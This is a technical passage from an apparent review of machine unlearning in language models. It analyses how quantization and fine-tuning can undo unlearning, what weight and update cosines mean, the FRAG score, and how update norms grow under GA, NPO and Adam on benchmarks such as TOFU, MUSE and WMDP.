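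$$L(\theta_u + \varepsilon) \approx L(\theta_u) + g^\top \varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian at the unlearned model. If the loss curves sharply, even a small $\varepsilon$ raises it a lot. In an example from MUSE, moving the unlearned model along two random directions raised the forget loss much faster than the retain loss. On this account, forgetting works only in a narrow region around $\theta_u$, and rounding pushes the model out of it.

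This explanation also fits the return of utility if the damage to it was as fragile as the forgetting. Knowledge from ordinary training is evidently more robust, since the quantized original model keeps most of it.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to round the most sensitive rows of weights during unlearning and train only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On news, this lowered the 4-bit score for GA with a KL penalty from 33.8 to 22.2. SURE had reached 19.3, but with lower utility (32.5, compared with 38.9 for Wang and colleagues' method). The improvement does not settle which explanation is right, because rounding during training may lead to a flatter region, as they intend, but may also push weights over the rounding boundaries until the rounded model forgets. Wang and colleagues took their scores for the untreated methods from Zhang and colleagues, so those scores do not independently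 confirm the original finding.

Abitante and colleagues reran the methods on MUSE, using Llama-2-7B for both datasets, and their results look quite different from the earlier study's. With ordinary full fine-tuning, GradDiff's score for reproducing the books was zero at both full precision and 4 bits. Utility fell at 4 bits, from 68.7 to 53.8 for GradDiff and from 54.6 to 41.2 for NPO with retain training. On news, the two GA variants with a retain term had forgotten little before quantization. The two NPO variants had more than halved the original model's score, and at 4 bits their scores fell slightly further, from 26.9 to 23.9 and from 24.0 to 22.1. These scores mainly show a general loss of ability at 4 bits, although Abitante and colleagues present them as a failure of unlearning under quantization. They tuned the weight of the retain term separately, which may explain part of the difference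 between the studies.

Their LoRA runs were often more stable. For NPO with retain training on the books, quantizing to 4 bits lowered utility by 1.6 points with LoRA and 9.9 points with full fine-tuning. For GA with a KL penalty, LoRA reduced the score on questions about the books to zero, and the score remained zero at 4 bits. The paper doesn't report the size of the updates, so these runs don't show that larger changes made LoRA more stable.

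A much larger test on TOFU also found little change. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, quantized 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits. They measured the stability of each score as

$$1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the scores before and after quantization. They averaged it over the models that had kept at least 80% of the original's utility and counted as unlearned. Extraction strength had a stability of 0.97, which corresponds to a change of about 6%. For comparison, the rise from 14.1 to 33.8 in Zhang and colleagues' table gives 0.59. Lee and colleagues also warn that quantization can lower a score simply by making the model write worse, which can look like better forgetting.

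*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization partly undid a newer method's unlearning on MUSE. The model's score for reproducing news text rose by 4.7 points, to 5.8, and its score on questions about the news rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8. Neither score rose on the books.

Unlearning therefore sometimes fails badly at 4 bits. The size of the quantization step alone cannot explain why the results differ so much.

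### A measurement that would decide

To find out whether the update itself survives, one can quantize both models exactly as for deployment, subtract them, and project the difference on the original update:

$$p = \frac{\big(Q(\theta_u) - Q(\theta_0)\big) \cdot \Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

If $p$ is close to 1, rounding has preserved the update on average, and if it is close to 0, rounding has erased it. In the example with a million weights, $p$ is 1 even though 99.8% of them don't change. The cosine between the original update and the difference between the quantized models is only 0.045, because that difference is 22 times as long as the update and consists mostly of noise. The low cosine and the high share of unchanged weights would both wrongly suggest that rounding had erased the update. None of the unlearning studies above reports $p$.

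The closest published measurement is of ordinary fine-tuning. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the large model DeepSeek-V3 to answer in a particular style and then quantized it to an 8-bit floating-point format. They compared the quantized model with the unquantized base model, so the difference they measured includes the full rounding error as well as the change from fine-tuning.

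| Way of choosing the quantization scale | Cosine with the original update | Style score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 1.000 | 1.709 |
| Largest weight in each block | 0.239 | 1.081 |
| Smallest rounding error, narrowest search | 0.235 | 0.260 |
| Most signs of the update preserved, middle search range | 0.363 | 1.718 |

The base model's style score was 0.215. The second and third rows have almost the same cosine, but the model kept 58% of its style gain in one case and 3% in the other. The base weights were originally released in an 8-bit format, which may explain the difference. The search for the smallest rounding error may have recovered that format's grid, on which small changes disappear.

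For unlearning, a high value of $p$ would not guarantee that the model still forgets, because the noise could outweigh the update. A further control could test this by adding the exact update $\Delta$ to the quantized original model, at 16-bit precision or higher, and running the forgetting tests on $Q(\theta_0) + \Delta$. This model has the original's rounding error but the complete update. If it still forgets while $Q(\theta_u)$ does not, rounding has damaged the update. If it also reproduces the forgotten text, the forgetting was too fragile to withstand the rounding error, and the half-step argument is not needed to explain the failure.

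## Cosine: the direction of the weights and of the update

Unlearning research uses "cosine" for two different quantities. The *weight cosine* compares the original weights $\theta_0$ with the unlearned weights $\theta_u$. The *update cosine* compares the weight update $\Delta$ with another direction, such as the change made by an earlier fine-tuning run. The same unlearning run can have a weight cosine of 0.99998 and an update cosine of −0.9.

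### The weight cosine

$$\cos(\theta_0, \theta_u) = \frac{\theta_0 \cdot \theta_u}{\|\theta_0\|\,\|\theta_u\|}$$

Suppose the update is at right angles to the original weights and has a relative norm of $r$. Then $\theta_0 \cdot \theta_u = \theta_0 \cdot (\theta_0 + \Delta) = \|\theta_0\|^2$, and by Pythagoras $\|\theta_u\| = \|\theta_0\|\sqrt{1 + r^2}$. The cosine is therefore

$$\cos(\theta_0, \theta_u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}} \approx 1 - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

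| Relative update norm $r$ | Weight cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9999995 | 0.06° |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.6° |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 5.7° |

The weight cosine gives almost no information beyond the relative norm $r$. If the update has a cosine of $a$ with the original weights, the weight cosine is roughly $1 - r^2(1 - a^2)/2$, so the only new information is $a$, which is easier to read when reported directly.

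An update can also damage a model while the weight cosine stays near 1. In the TOFU run where GA reduced utility to zero, the relative norm $r$ was below 0.6%. The weight cosine is at least $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ whatever the update's direction, so it was above 0.99998. The retrained model worked normally even though it was further away, with a cosine that could have been as low as 0.9999.

The weight cosine doesn't detect pure rescaling. Multiplying every weight by 1.1 gives a relative norm of 10% and a weight cosine of exactly 1, although it changes what most language models compute. Ignoring length makes sense in some simpler networks, such as two-layer ReLU classifiers where scaling all the trained weights by the same positive number scales the output but leaves the predicted class unchanged. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) bounds a cosine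 between weight vectors for such a classifier, one of them built without the forgotten example.

Rounding can also hide the change. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the cosine rounds to exactly 1 if the relative change $r$ is below about 0.00024. In bfloat16 the gap is 0.004, and the cosine rounds to 1 for any relative change below about 6%. Summing billions of products can introduce even larger errors, so the sums need 64-bit precision.

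### Reports of nearly unchanged weights

A limited search found no unlearning paper that reports the cosine between a whole model's weights before and after unlearning. The closest results are for small parts of models, such as the toxicity-related neurons in the REPO study, whose weights kept a cosine very close to 1 with their original values. But a neuron whose weights change by 5%, at right angles to the original weights, still has a cosine of 0.999, so methods with cosines very close to 1 can still differ greatly.

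In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong and colleagues (2025) conclude that existing unlearning methods barely alter the vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts, and mostly suppress them while the model runs. Similarity between the vectors before and after unlearning would be weak evidence for this, since a small change can have a large effect. Their stronger evidence is that when they ablated the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

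Some papers report a cosine between activations rather than between weights or updates. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares the hidden states for the same input before and after unlearning. In five languages, the cosine stays very high for the first two-thirds of the layers and then drops sharply. The paper infers that unlearning mainly changes how the last layers produce the output and leaves the encoding of the sensitive knowledge largely intact. This inference is plausible, but a high cosine shows only that most of the vector is the same, and the part that encodes one fact could be small enough to disappear without changing the cosine much.

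### How large is a large update cosine?

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. If both vectors have length 1, their entries are typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size, so each product of two entries is about $1/N$, with a random sign. The sum of $N$ such products is typically

$$\sqrt{N} \times \frac{1}{N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The cosine between two random directions in weight space has a standard deviation of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for Zephyr-7B, so a cosine of 0.01 is hundreds of times larger than expected by chance.

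Random vectors are too lenient a standard, because real updates are not random in every direction. They have low rank in many matrices and are larger in some layers than in others. If two updates effectively vary over only 10,000 independent directions, chance alone gives cosines of around 0.01. A better baseline is the cosine between the unlearning update and an update from fine-tuning the same model on unrelated text.

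A cosine can also be far from chance and still account for little of the update. If the cosine between two vectors is $c$, a share $c^2$ of each vector's squared length lies along the other. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), which studies how to undo the effect of bad training data, compares an update from fine-tuning on a proxy for the bad data with one from fine-tuning on clean data. The cosine was consistently about −0.1, which the paper calls a mild but systematic opposition. The two directions seem to be related, but about 99% of each update's squared length is at right angles to the other.

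### Reversing the fine-tuning

On TOFU, the *fine-tuning displacement* $\tau = \theta_0 - \theta_p$ is the change in weights from training on the 200 invented authors, where $\theta_p$ are the pretrained weights. An update with a cosine of −1 to $\tau$ points straight back to $\theta_p$, so it removes what the model learned about the retained authors as well as the authors to be forgotten.

Plain task arithmetic is meant to avoid this by subtracting only the forget set's task vector, so its update has a cosine of −1 with that vector. The vector depends on which model the extra training starts from. PerTA starts from the pretrained model, while MUSE's version starts from the original model, which was already trained on the forget set.

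Even a vector learned only from the forget set can affect other knowledge. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* plots the 30 largest entries of the negated vector for TOFU's 1% forget set. Most of them point in the direction that raises the loss on the retain set. These are a tiny sample of the model's weights, but they are the ones that move furthest.

Small cosines between task vectors are often taken as a sign that one can subtract one task without harming the others. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves a version of this. If no two task vectors have a cosine above $\epsilon$ in absolute value, subtracting one changes the loss on another task $j$ by at most

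$$L_j\,C\left(\tfrac{3}{2} + \epsilon\right)$$

where $L_j$ and $C$ are constants and $C$ is small because fine-tuning changes the model little. The cosine plays a minor part in this guarantee. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 increases the bound only from $1.5\,L_jC$ to $2.5\,L_jC$, so most of the protection comes from $C$.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurements for a language model in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. They unlearned WMDP's hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B with NPO and with their own method, ILU. ILU adds a penalty meant to keep the forgetting stable during later fine-tuning. They then compared the directions of three weight updates: one from unlearning, one from fine-tuning the original model, and one from fine-tuning the unlearned model.

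| Directions compared | NPO | ILU |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning update and fine-tuning of the original model | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Unlearning update and fine-tuning of the unlearned model | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning of the original and of the unlearned model | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning after NPO partly reverses the unlearning update, while fine-tuning after ILU leaves it almost untouched. How much is reversed also depends on the lengths of the two updates, which they don't report. With a cosine of −0.41, fine-tuning undoes 41% of the unlearning update along the unlearning direction if both updates are equally long, but only 4% if the fine-tuning update is a tenth as long.

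The −0.92 is surprisingly strong, since it means that 85% of the squared length of NPO's update lies along the fine-tuning direction. Yet the same paper describes the task vectors of WMDP and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as nearly at right angles to each other. It doesn't specify which weights or which fine-tuning data these cosines cover. A restricted set of weights, or fine-tuning on text related to the forget set, might explain the −0.92. Without those details, there is little reason to expect other unlearning runs to oppose fine-tuning so closely.

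### The path to the retrained model

Returning to the pretrained model removes too much, so a better target direction is the path $\theta_r - \theta_0$ from the original to the retrained model. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, derive this path for a simplified model whose outputs change linearly with its weights. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps the part of a displacement the retain set can account for. Then

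$$\theta_r - \theta_0 = -(I - P)\,\tau$$

The retrained model keeps everything in $\tau$ that the retain set supports and lacks the rest. It follows that the cosine between this path and $\tau$ is

$$-\frac{\|(I - P)\,\tau\|}{\|\tau\|}$$

If the part specific to the forget set is 30% as long as the whole displacement, the ideal update has a cosine of −0.3 with $\tau$. A value closer to −1 would mean that unlearning also reversed what the model learned from the retain set.

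Luong and Chen estimate the direction without a retrained model. They move the original weights part of the way back to the pretrained ones, then train briefly on the retain set. In the linear theory, the net movement points exactly toward the retrained model. They report no weight cosines, but they checked the predictions on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. When they scaled the movement up to full length, the log-probability of the forget set's answers fell by 1.9 per token beyond the baseline drift, compared with a true gap of 2.45 between the original and retrained models. However, the log-probability of correct answers about authors the model had never seen rose by 0.96, so the movement was not specific to the forget set.

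Their unlearning method, SHIFT, uses these changes in prediction as training targets. Leaving out the retain step makes the estimated direction exactly $-\tau$, yet this only lowered the finished model's combined score for forgetting and utility from 0.623 to 0.617. At twice the learning rate, the model ended up nearly twice as far from the retrained model's scores. The choice of direction matters less here than the theory suggests, perhaps because SHIFT applies the targets only to forget examples and separately keeps the predictions on retain data stable.

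The theory also leaves out chance. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, measured the effect of chance on an image classifier made to forget five classes of trees. For each model, they reported the difference between its displacement from the starting weights and that of a retrained model, divided by the length of the retrained model's displacement. If two displacements have equal length and their relative difference is $e$, their cosine is $1 - e^2/2$. The last column is calculated assuming equal lengths.

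| Model compared with a retrained model | Relative distance | Approximate cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A second retrained model | 0.72–0.73 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Original model | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Unmerge, their own method | 0.750–0.754 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning with random labels | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| SalUn, random labels on selected weights | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The original model, which still recognizes the trees, is almost as close to a retrained model as two retrained models are to each other. Nearly all of the distance between the original and retrained models therefore seems to come from chance. None of the unlearning methods reduced this distance, although Unmerge brought the model's outputs on the forget set closer to the retrained model's than the random-label methods did.

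This limits the cosine that even perfect unlearning can achieve. Suppose the path has a length of $d$ and consists of a chance part of length $c$ and, at right angles to it, a part due to the forget set. An update that reproduces the forget part exactly has a cosine with the path of

$$\sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{c}{d}\right)^2}$$

With $c$ between 0.72 and 0.73 and $d = 0.75$, the limit is 0.23 to 0.28. The limit is 0.56 for TOFU's 10% forget set and Llama-3.2-1B, where chance may account for about 2.7 of the total distance of 3.26. A low cosine with the path to one retrained model is therefore weak evidence that unlearning failed. Averaging the weights of several retrained models would help, but the chance part from the original model would remain.

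The order of the original training data causes a further problem. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two linear models that learned the same datasets A and B in opposite orders. When both undergo the same gradient ascent, the difference $\delta$ between their weights develops as

$$\delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X$$

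where $X$ contains the $k$ forget examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the difference never shrinks. In a direction where $M$ has an eigenvalue of 0.1, it grows almost sevenfold in 20 steps. The same unlearning procedure thus drives the two models apart, and it cannot bring both to the same retrained model.

### Two seeds and two methods

The limited search found no cosines between unlearning updates from different seeds. For ordinary training, the available values range from 0.026 for the LoRA updates in the brain-activity study to about 0.74 for the retrained image classifiers.

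*NegMerge* (2024) fine-tunes several models on the forget set with different training settings and averages their task vectors. It sets every entry to zero unless all the runs changed that weight in the same direction, then subtracts the result from the original model to unlearn the forget set. The researchers conjecture that the weights with consistent signs are the ones that matter for the forget set.

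If the signs of the changes were random, two runs would match on half of the weights, and five runs would all match on 6%. If the changes follow a bell curve, the share of matching signs for two runs with a cosine of $c$ is $1 - \arccos(c)/\pi$, or about 76% for a cosine of 0.74. Agreement above chance may not reflect the forgotten facts, because all the runs also learn the format and style of the forget set, which the retain set may share.

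I also found no measured cosines between the updates of GA, NPO and RMU, but the losses and trained weights allow some predictions. Without a retain term, NPO begins exactly as GA does, so on the same batch their updates start with a cosine of 1 and diverge later.

RMU's cosine with GA has to be low when RMU trains only three matrices. If GA spreads its changes evenly over Zephyr-7B's weights, those three matrices account for only 2.4% of the squared norm of GA's update. The cosine then cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.024}$, or 0.16, even if both methods change the three matrices in the same direction. Comparing only the matrices that both methods trained would remove this limit.

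### How FRAG compares the update with important weights

Chen and colleagues use a cosine differently in their Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), a score meant to predict whether forgetting will survive further fine-tuning. It measures whether an update falls on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

They run the original model on 128 short sequences from each set and record how strongly each input of each matrix is active. Let $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ be the activity of input $j$ on forget and retain text. Each weight $W_{ij}$ then gets two importance scores:

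$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $D_{ij} = (\Delta W_{ij})^2$ for the squared update, the score is

$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

Each cosine covers all the attention and MLP matrices together, so large changes in a few important layers count for more than they would in an average over layers.

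Activations are useful here because the gradient of $W_{ij}$ is proportional to the activity of input $j$. If an input is active on forget text but inactive on retain text, fine-tuning on retain text alone cannot change that input's weights, so it cannot undo an edit to them. This argument is weaker when the fine-tuning data include the forget set.

Take a matrix with two inputs. The first is twice as active on forget text as on retain text, and the second is half as active. The scores are

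$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0.5 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0.5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both $F$ and $R$ have a norm of 4.61. The following three updates all have an update norm of 2:

| Update | $\cos(F, D)$ | $\cos(R, D)$ | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the upper-left weight to zero | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Change every weight by 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
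| Set the lower-right weight to zero | 0.22 | 0.87 | −0.65 |

The even update has a forget cosine of 0.81 although it targets nothing. No entry in $F$, $R$ or $D$ is negative, so products cannot cancel and the chance level is far above $1/\sqrt{N}$. For random noise added to weights that follow a bell curve, the expected cosine is about 0.46 if all inputs are equally active on both sets. Chen and colleagues measured about 0.38 when they added noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B. Their pruning method, FRP, reached only 0.22, so the forget cosine alone would rank noise above FRP. Subtracting the retain cosine reversed the order, giving 0.092 for FRP and 0.004 for noise.

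FRP scores high partly because it uses $F$ and $R$ to choose which weights to remove. The scores of methods that change many weights slightly are also hard to interpret. On the same Qwen model, RMU scored 0.002, less than the noise, even though RMU lowered the security score and the noise hardly changed it.

Squaring the update also discards its sign. Changing the upper-left weight from 2 to 4 gives the same FRAG as changing it from 2 to 0, and an update $-\Delta$ that strengthened the forgotten knowledge would score the same as $\Delta$. FRAG measures only where an update falls, so telling forgetting from reinforcement requires a signed comparison, such as the cosine between $\Delta$ and the gradient of the loss on the forget set.

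## How the update grows with steps, learning rate and other settings

How far a given method moves the weights depends on the number and size of the steps. In theory, the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps for GA, but only logarithmically for NPO. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most unlearning runs use Adam or AdamW, which limit how far a weight can move in one step.

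### Linear growth for GA, logarithmic growth for NPO

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced NPO, proved this result for logistic regression, a model far simpler than a language model. It has a single weight vector $\theta$ and gives an input vector $x$ the label 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-x \cdot \theta}}$$

The number $x \cdot \theta$ is the logit. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ minimizes the GA or NPO loss on $n$ forget examples, without a retain term. The main assumptions are:

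- The input vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as forget examples.
- The lengths of the inputs lie between two fixed positive limits, and the starting weights also have a limited length.
- The inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, with no dot product larger than a small constant divided by $n$.
- For NPO, the learning rate is at most 1.

Zhang and colleagues measure distance by how far the logits of the forget examples have moved. If $b_i$ is the change in the logit of example $i$, the distance after $t$ steps is, up to constant factors,

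$$\sqrt{b_1^2 + \dots + b_n^2} \;\sim\; \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\text{ for GA}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{\eta t}{n}\right) \;\text{ for NPO}$$

In this setting, the ordinary update norm grows in the same way. Every gradient is a combination of the input vectors, which are nearly perpendicular, so the squared update norm is roughly the sum of $b_i^2 / \|x_i\|^2$.

The difference between the two methods comes from NPO's adaptive weight. Take one forget example with label 1, and let $\pi$ be the probability the model gives to that label:

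1. A GA step lowers the logit by about $\frac{\eta}{n}(1 - \pi)\|x\|^2$. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, steps for other examples hardly affect it.
2. As the model forgets, $\pi$ approaches zero and $1 - \pi$ approaches 1. The logit then falls by the same amount at every step, so the total is proportional to $t$.
3. NPO multiplies each step by $2r^\beta/(r^\beta + 1)$, where $r$ is the current probability divided by the original one. Once the logit has fallen by a large amount $s$, $r$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-s}$ and the factor to $e^{-\beta s}$.
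4. Each further fall therefore makes the next one smaller. For some constant $k$, the process approximately follows

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\,e^{-\beta s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + \beta k t)$$

The table uses a simple calculation to show how strongly the total fall in an answer's log-probability depends on $\beta$. The calculation assumes that each GA step lowers the log-probability by 0.1 and that NPO multiplies this amount by its factor.

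| Steps | GA | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 29 | 5.3 |

The NPO update keeps growing, since a logarithm has no upper limit. But with $\beta = 1$, going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds only 2.4 to it, compared with 90 for GA. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting on TOFU, the two methods stay close for much longer.

On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues tracked how far the model's predictions on the forget set moved from the original model's, but not how far the weights moved. The distance between predictions grew very rapidly under GA and levelled off under NPO. With the 1% forget set, GA came closest to the retrained model's behaviour at the sixth step and then quickly got worse.

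### Unbounded growth and a bounded remedy

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) analyse networks with several layers in *Stable Forgetting*. Such a network computes its logits as $z = Wa$, where $W$ is the last weight matrix and $a$ is its input vector of activations. The gradient of the ordinary training loss with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct label and zeros elsewhere.

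In ordinary training, $p$ approaches $e_y$ and the gradient shrinks toward zero. Gradient ascent pushes $p$ away from $e_y$, so the gradient stays away from zero. If the loss goes to infinity, the logits must too. If the activations $a$ stay bounded, the matrix $W$ must then grow without limit. If the activations are unbounded, the gradient for $W$, $(p - e_y)\,a^\top$, becomes arbitrarily large at some steps. Another theorem extends the instability to earlier layers.

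The proof covers pure gradient ascent in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without attention. The evidence for GradDiff is an experiment with the small language model Phi-1.5, using rank-4 LoRA and TOFU's 10% forget set. The gradient norm climbed to about 10⁵ over 1,000 steps. Garg and colleagues also found that weights and gradients grew much faster in the MLP layers than in the attention layers.

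Ordinary runs may never approach the limit the theorem describes. On TOFU, GA destroyed the 1B model's utility with a relative update norm below 0.6%, so a model can collapse long before its weights become large.

Their remedy changes the LoRA update in the MLP layers from $BA$ to $\phi(BA)$, where $\phi$ is a bounded function applied to each entry. They used $\tanh$ and $\sin(\omega\,\cdot)$, which both keep each entry between −1 and 1. With the sine, the gradient norm stayed between 10 and 100, and the update settled after about 300 steps. GradDiff with ordinary LoRA left the model with a utility of 0.28 and a forget quality of 10⁻¹⁵. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the model's answers with the retrained model's, and values above 0.05 count as good. The sine version reached a utility of 0.52 and a forget quality of 0.94, and the tanh version reached 0.49 and 0.34.

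The bound is too loose to explain by itself why the updates stayed moderate. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it allows an update norm of up to 4,096, while the matrix's own norm would be about 82 if its weights have an RMS size of 0.02. The sine also raises the rank of the update, which could account for some of the better scores. The tanh result is more informative, because $\tanh(x)$ is almost equal to $x$ for small $x$. The tanh version should behave much like ordinary LoRA unless some entries become large, so the difference in results suggests that some did. Garg and colleagues leave open whether an explicit penalty on the size of the weights would work as well.

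### How far Adam lets a weight move

Plain gradient descent changes a weight by the learning rate times the gradient, so a gradient ten times as large gives a step ten times as large. Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v_i$, of its square. It then takes the step

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, $m_i$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{v_i}$ equals its absolute value, so the weight moves by one learning rate, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m_i$ shrinks and the weight moves less. With the usual settings, a sudden large gradient after a long quiet period can move a weight by about three learning rates, but this should be rare.

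A weight can therefore move at most about as far as the sum of the learning rates over all steps:

$$|\Delta_i| \lesssim \sum_t \eta_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\Delta\| \lesssim \sqrt{N}\,\sum_t \eta_t$$

AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At the usual weight decay of 0.01, this removes less than a thousandth of a percent of each weight over a whole TOFU run.

The optimizer can matter more than the learning rate. In one test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the retrained 1B model for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Its utility was practically unchanged at 0.592 with plain stochastic gradient descent, but fell to 0.446 with AdamW.

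For TOFU's 10% forget set, the limit follows from the default settings of OpenUnlearning, which Chen and colleagues used. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* lists them as ten epochs, the first of which is a warm-up, a batch size of 32 and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵. According to *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), which also used OpenUnlearning, the learning rate rises linearly during the warm-up and then falls linearly.

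- The forget set has 400 question-answer pairs, which make 12.5 batches per epoch and about 125 steps in ten epochs.
- A rate that rises from zero to its peak and falls back to zero in straight lines averages half the peak, or 0.5 × 10⁻⁵.
- The learning rates add up to 125 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 6.25 × 10⁻⁴.
- The 1B model has 1.24 billion weights, and the square root of that number is about 35,200.
- The update norm can therefore be at most about 35,200 × 6.25 × 10⁻⁴ = 22.

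GA's update had a norm of 1.311, or 6% of this limit. The RMS change per weight was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, less than four steps at the peak learning rate.

Most of the possible movement must have cancelled out or never happened. If every weight took full-sized steps in random directions, the norm would be about 2.3, still well above 1.311. Several things could make the steps smaller. Adam averages squared gradients over many steps, so large gradients early in the run shrink later steps. For weights with extremely small gradients, $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator, which also shrinks the step. The example configuration from Dorna and colleagues loads the 1B model in bfloat16, so rounding may also have erased many steps, unless the runs kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Chen and colleagues do not say whether their runs did.

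The limit can also help identify unusual settings. On WMDP's security questions with Qwen2.5-14B, Chen and colleagues report norms of 288.5 for GA and 507.1 for GradDiff. A norm of 507.1 over about 14.8 billion weights means an RMS change of 4.2 × 10⁻³. At a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, that would take more than 400 steps even if no weight ever reversed direction. The run probably used a much higher learning rate, many more steps or both. Despite its larger update, GradDiff damaged general knowledge far less than GA did, with an MMLU score of 72.6% compared with 27.0%.

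### Update norms by forget-set size

Chen and colleagues measured the norm for three sizes of forget set. The table also lists the Adam limit, calculated as above. The number of steps is a range because it depends on how the training code handles an incomplete last batch.

| Model and forget set | Steps | Adam limit | GA | GradDiff | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1% | 10–20 | 1.8–3.5 | 0.361 | 0.314 | 0.353 | 0.284 |
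| 1B, 5% | 60–70 | 11–12 | 0.936 | 0.614 | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| 1B, 10% | 120–130 | 21–23 | 1.311 | 0.773 | 1.065 | 1.264 |
| 3B, 1% | 10–20 | 2.8–5.7 | 0.576 | 0.503 | 1.032 | 0.877 |
| 3B, 5% | 60–70 | 17–20 | 1.473 | 1.046 | 2.024 | 2.272 |
| 3B, 10% | 120–130 | 34–37 | 2.041 | 1.257 | 2.559 | 3.082 |

(For RMU, the limit is lower because some layers do not change.)

Every update norm rises with the size of the forget set, but more slowly than the number of steps. Going from the 5% set to the 10% set doubles the steps, but on the 1B model it raised the norm by 40% for GA, 30% for NPO, 26% for GradDiff and 69% for RMU.

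The theorem predicts that the update grows in proportion to $t$ when the forget set stays fixed and the number of steps increases. Here the number of epochs is fixed at ten, so a larger forget set brings both more steps and more examples. GA's slow growth is therefore not evidence against the theorem.

In the theorem's setting, each example's logit would then move equally far regardless of the forget set's size. With $n$ nearly perpendicular examples, the norm of the weight update would grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for both GA and NPO. Doubling the forget set should therefore raise the norm by 41%, which is close to the increases measured for GA on the two models (40% and 39%). The match may be a coincidence, since random steps in weight space would also produce square-root growth.

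These runs therefore don't show whether the norm grows linearly or logarithmically with the number of steps. Finding out would require saving the model after every epoch on one forget set, with a constant learning rate, and plotting the norm against the number of steps. Running the 1% set for 100 epochs would also help, because that takes roughly as many steps as ten epochs on the 10% set.

### Why NPO can move further than GA

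On the 1B model, NPO's norm was slightly smaller than GA's at every size, which is consistent with the theorem. On the 3B model, it was larger at every size, by 79%, 37% and 25%, so the theorem's ordering does not carry over directly to language models.

One possible reason, which none of these studies tested, is that Adam is insensitive to the scale of the gradient. If NPO's factor multiplied every gradient by 0.1 throughout the run, both $m_i$ and $\sqrt{v_i}$ would shrink tenfold, so the steps would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that loss weights do not change the effective learning rate, because AdamW is scale-invariant in practice.

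Adam doesn't cancel NPO's factor completely, however, because the factor starts at 1 and falls during the run. The average $v_i$ normally covers about the last 1,000 steps, which is longer than a whole TOFU run. If the gradient drops to a tenth of its size halfway through, the steps at the end of the run are about 14% of full size, compared with 10% under plain gradient descent.

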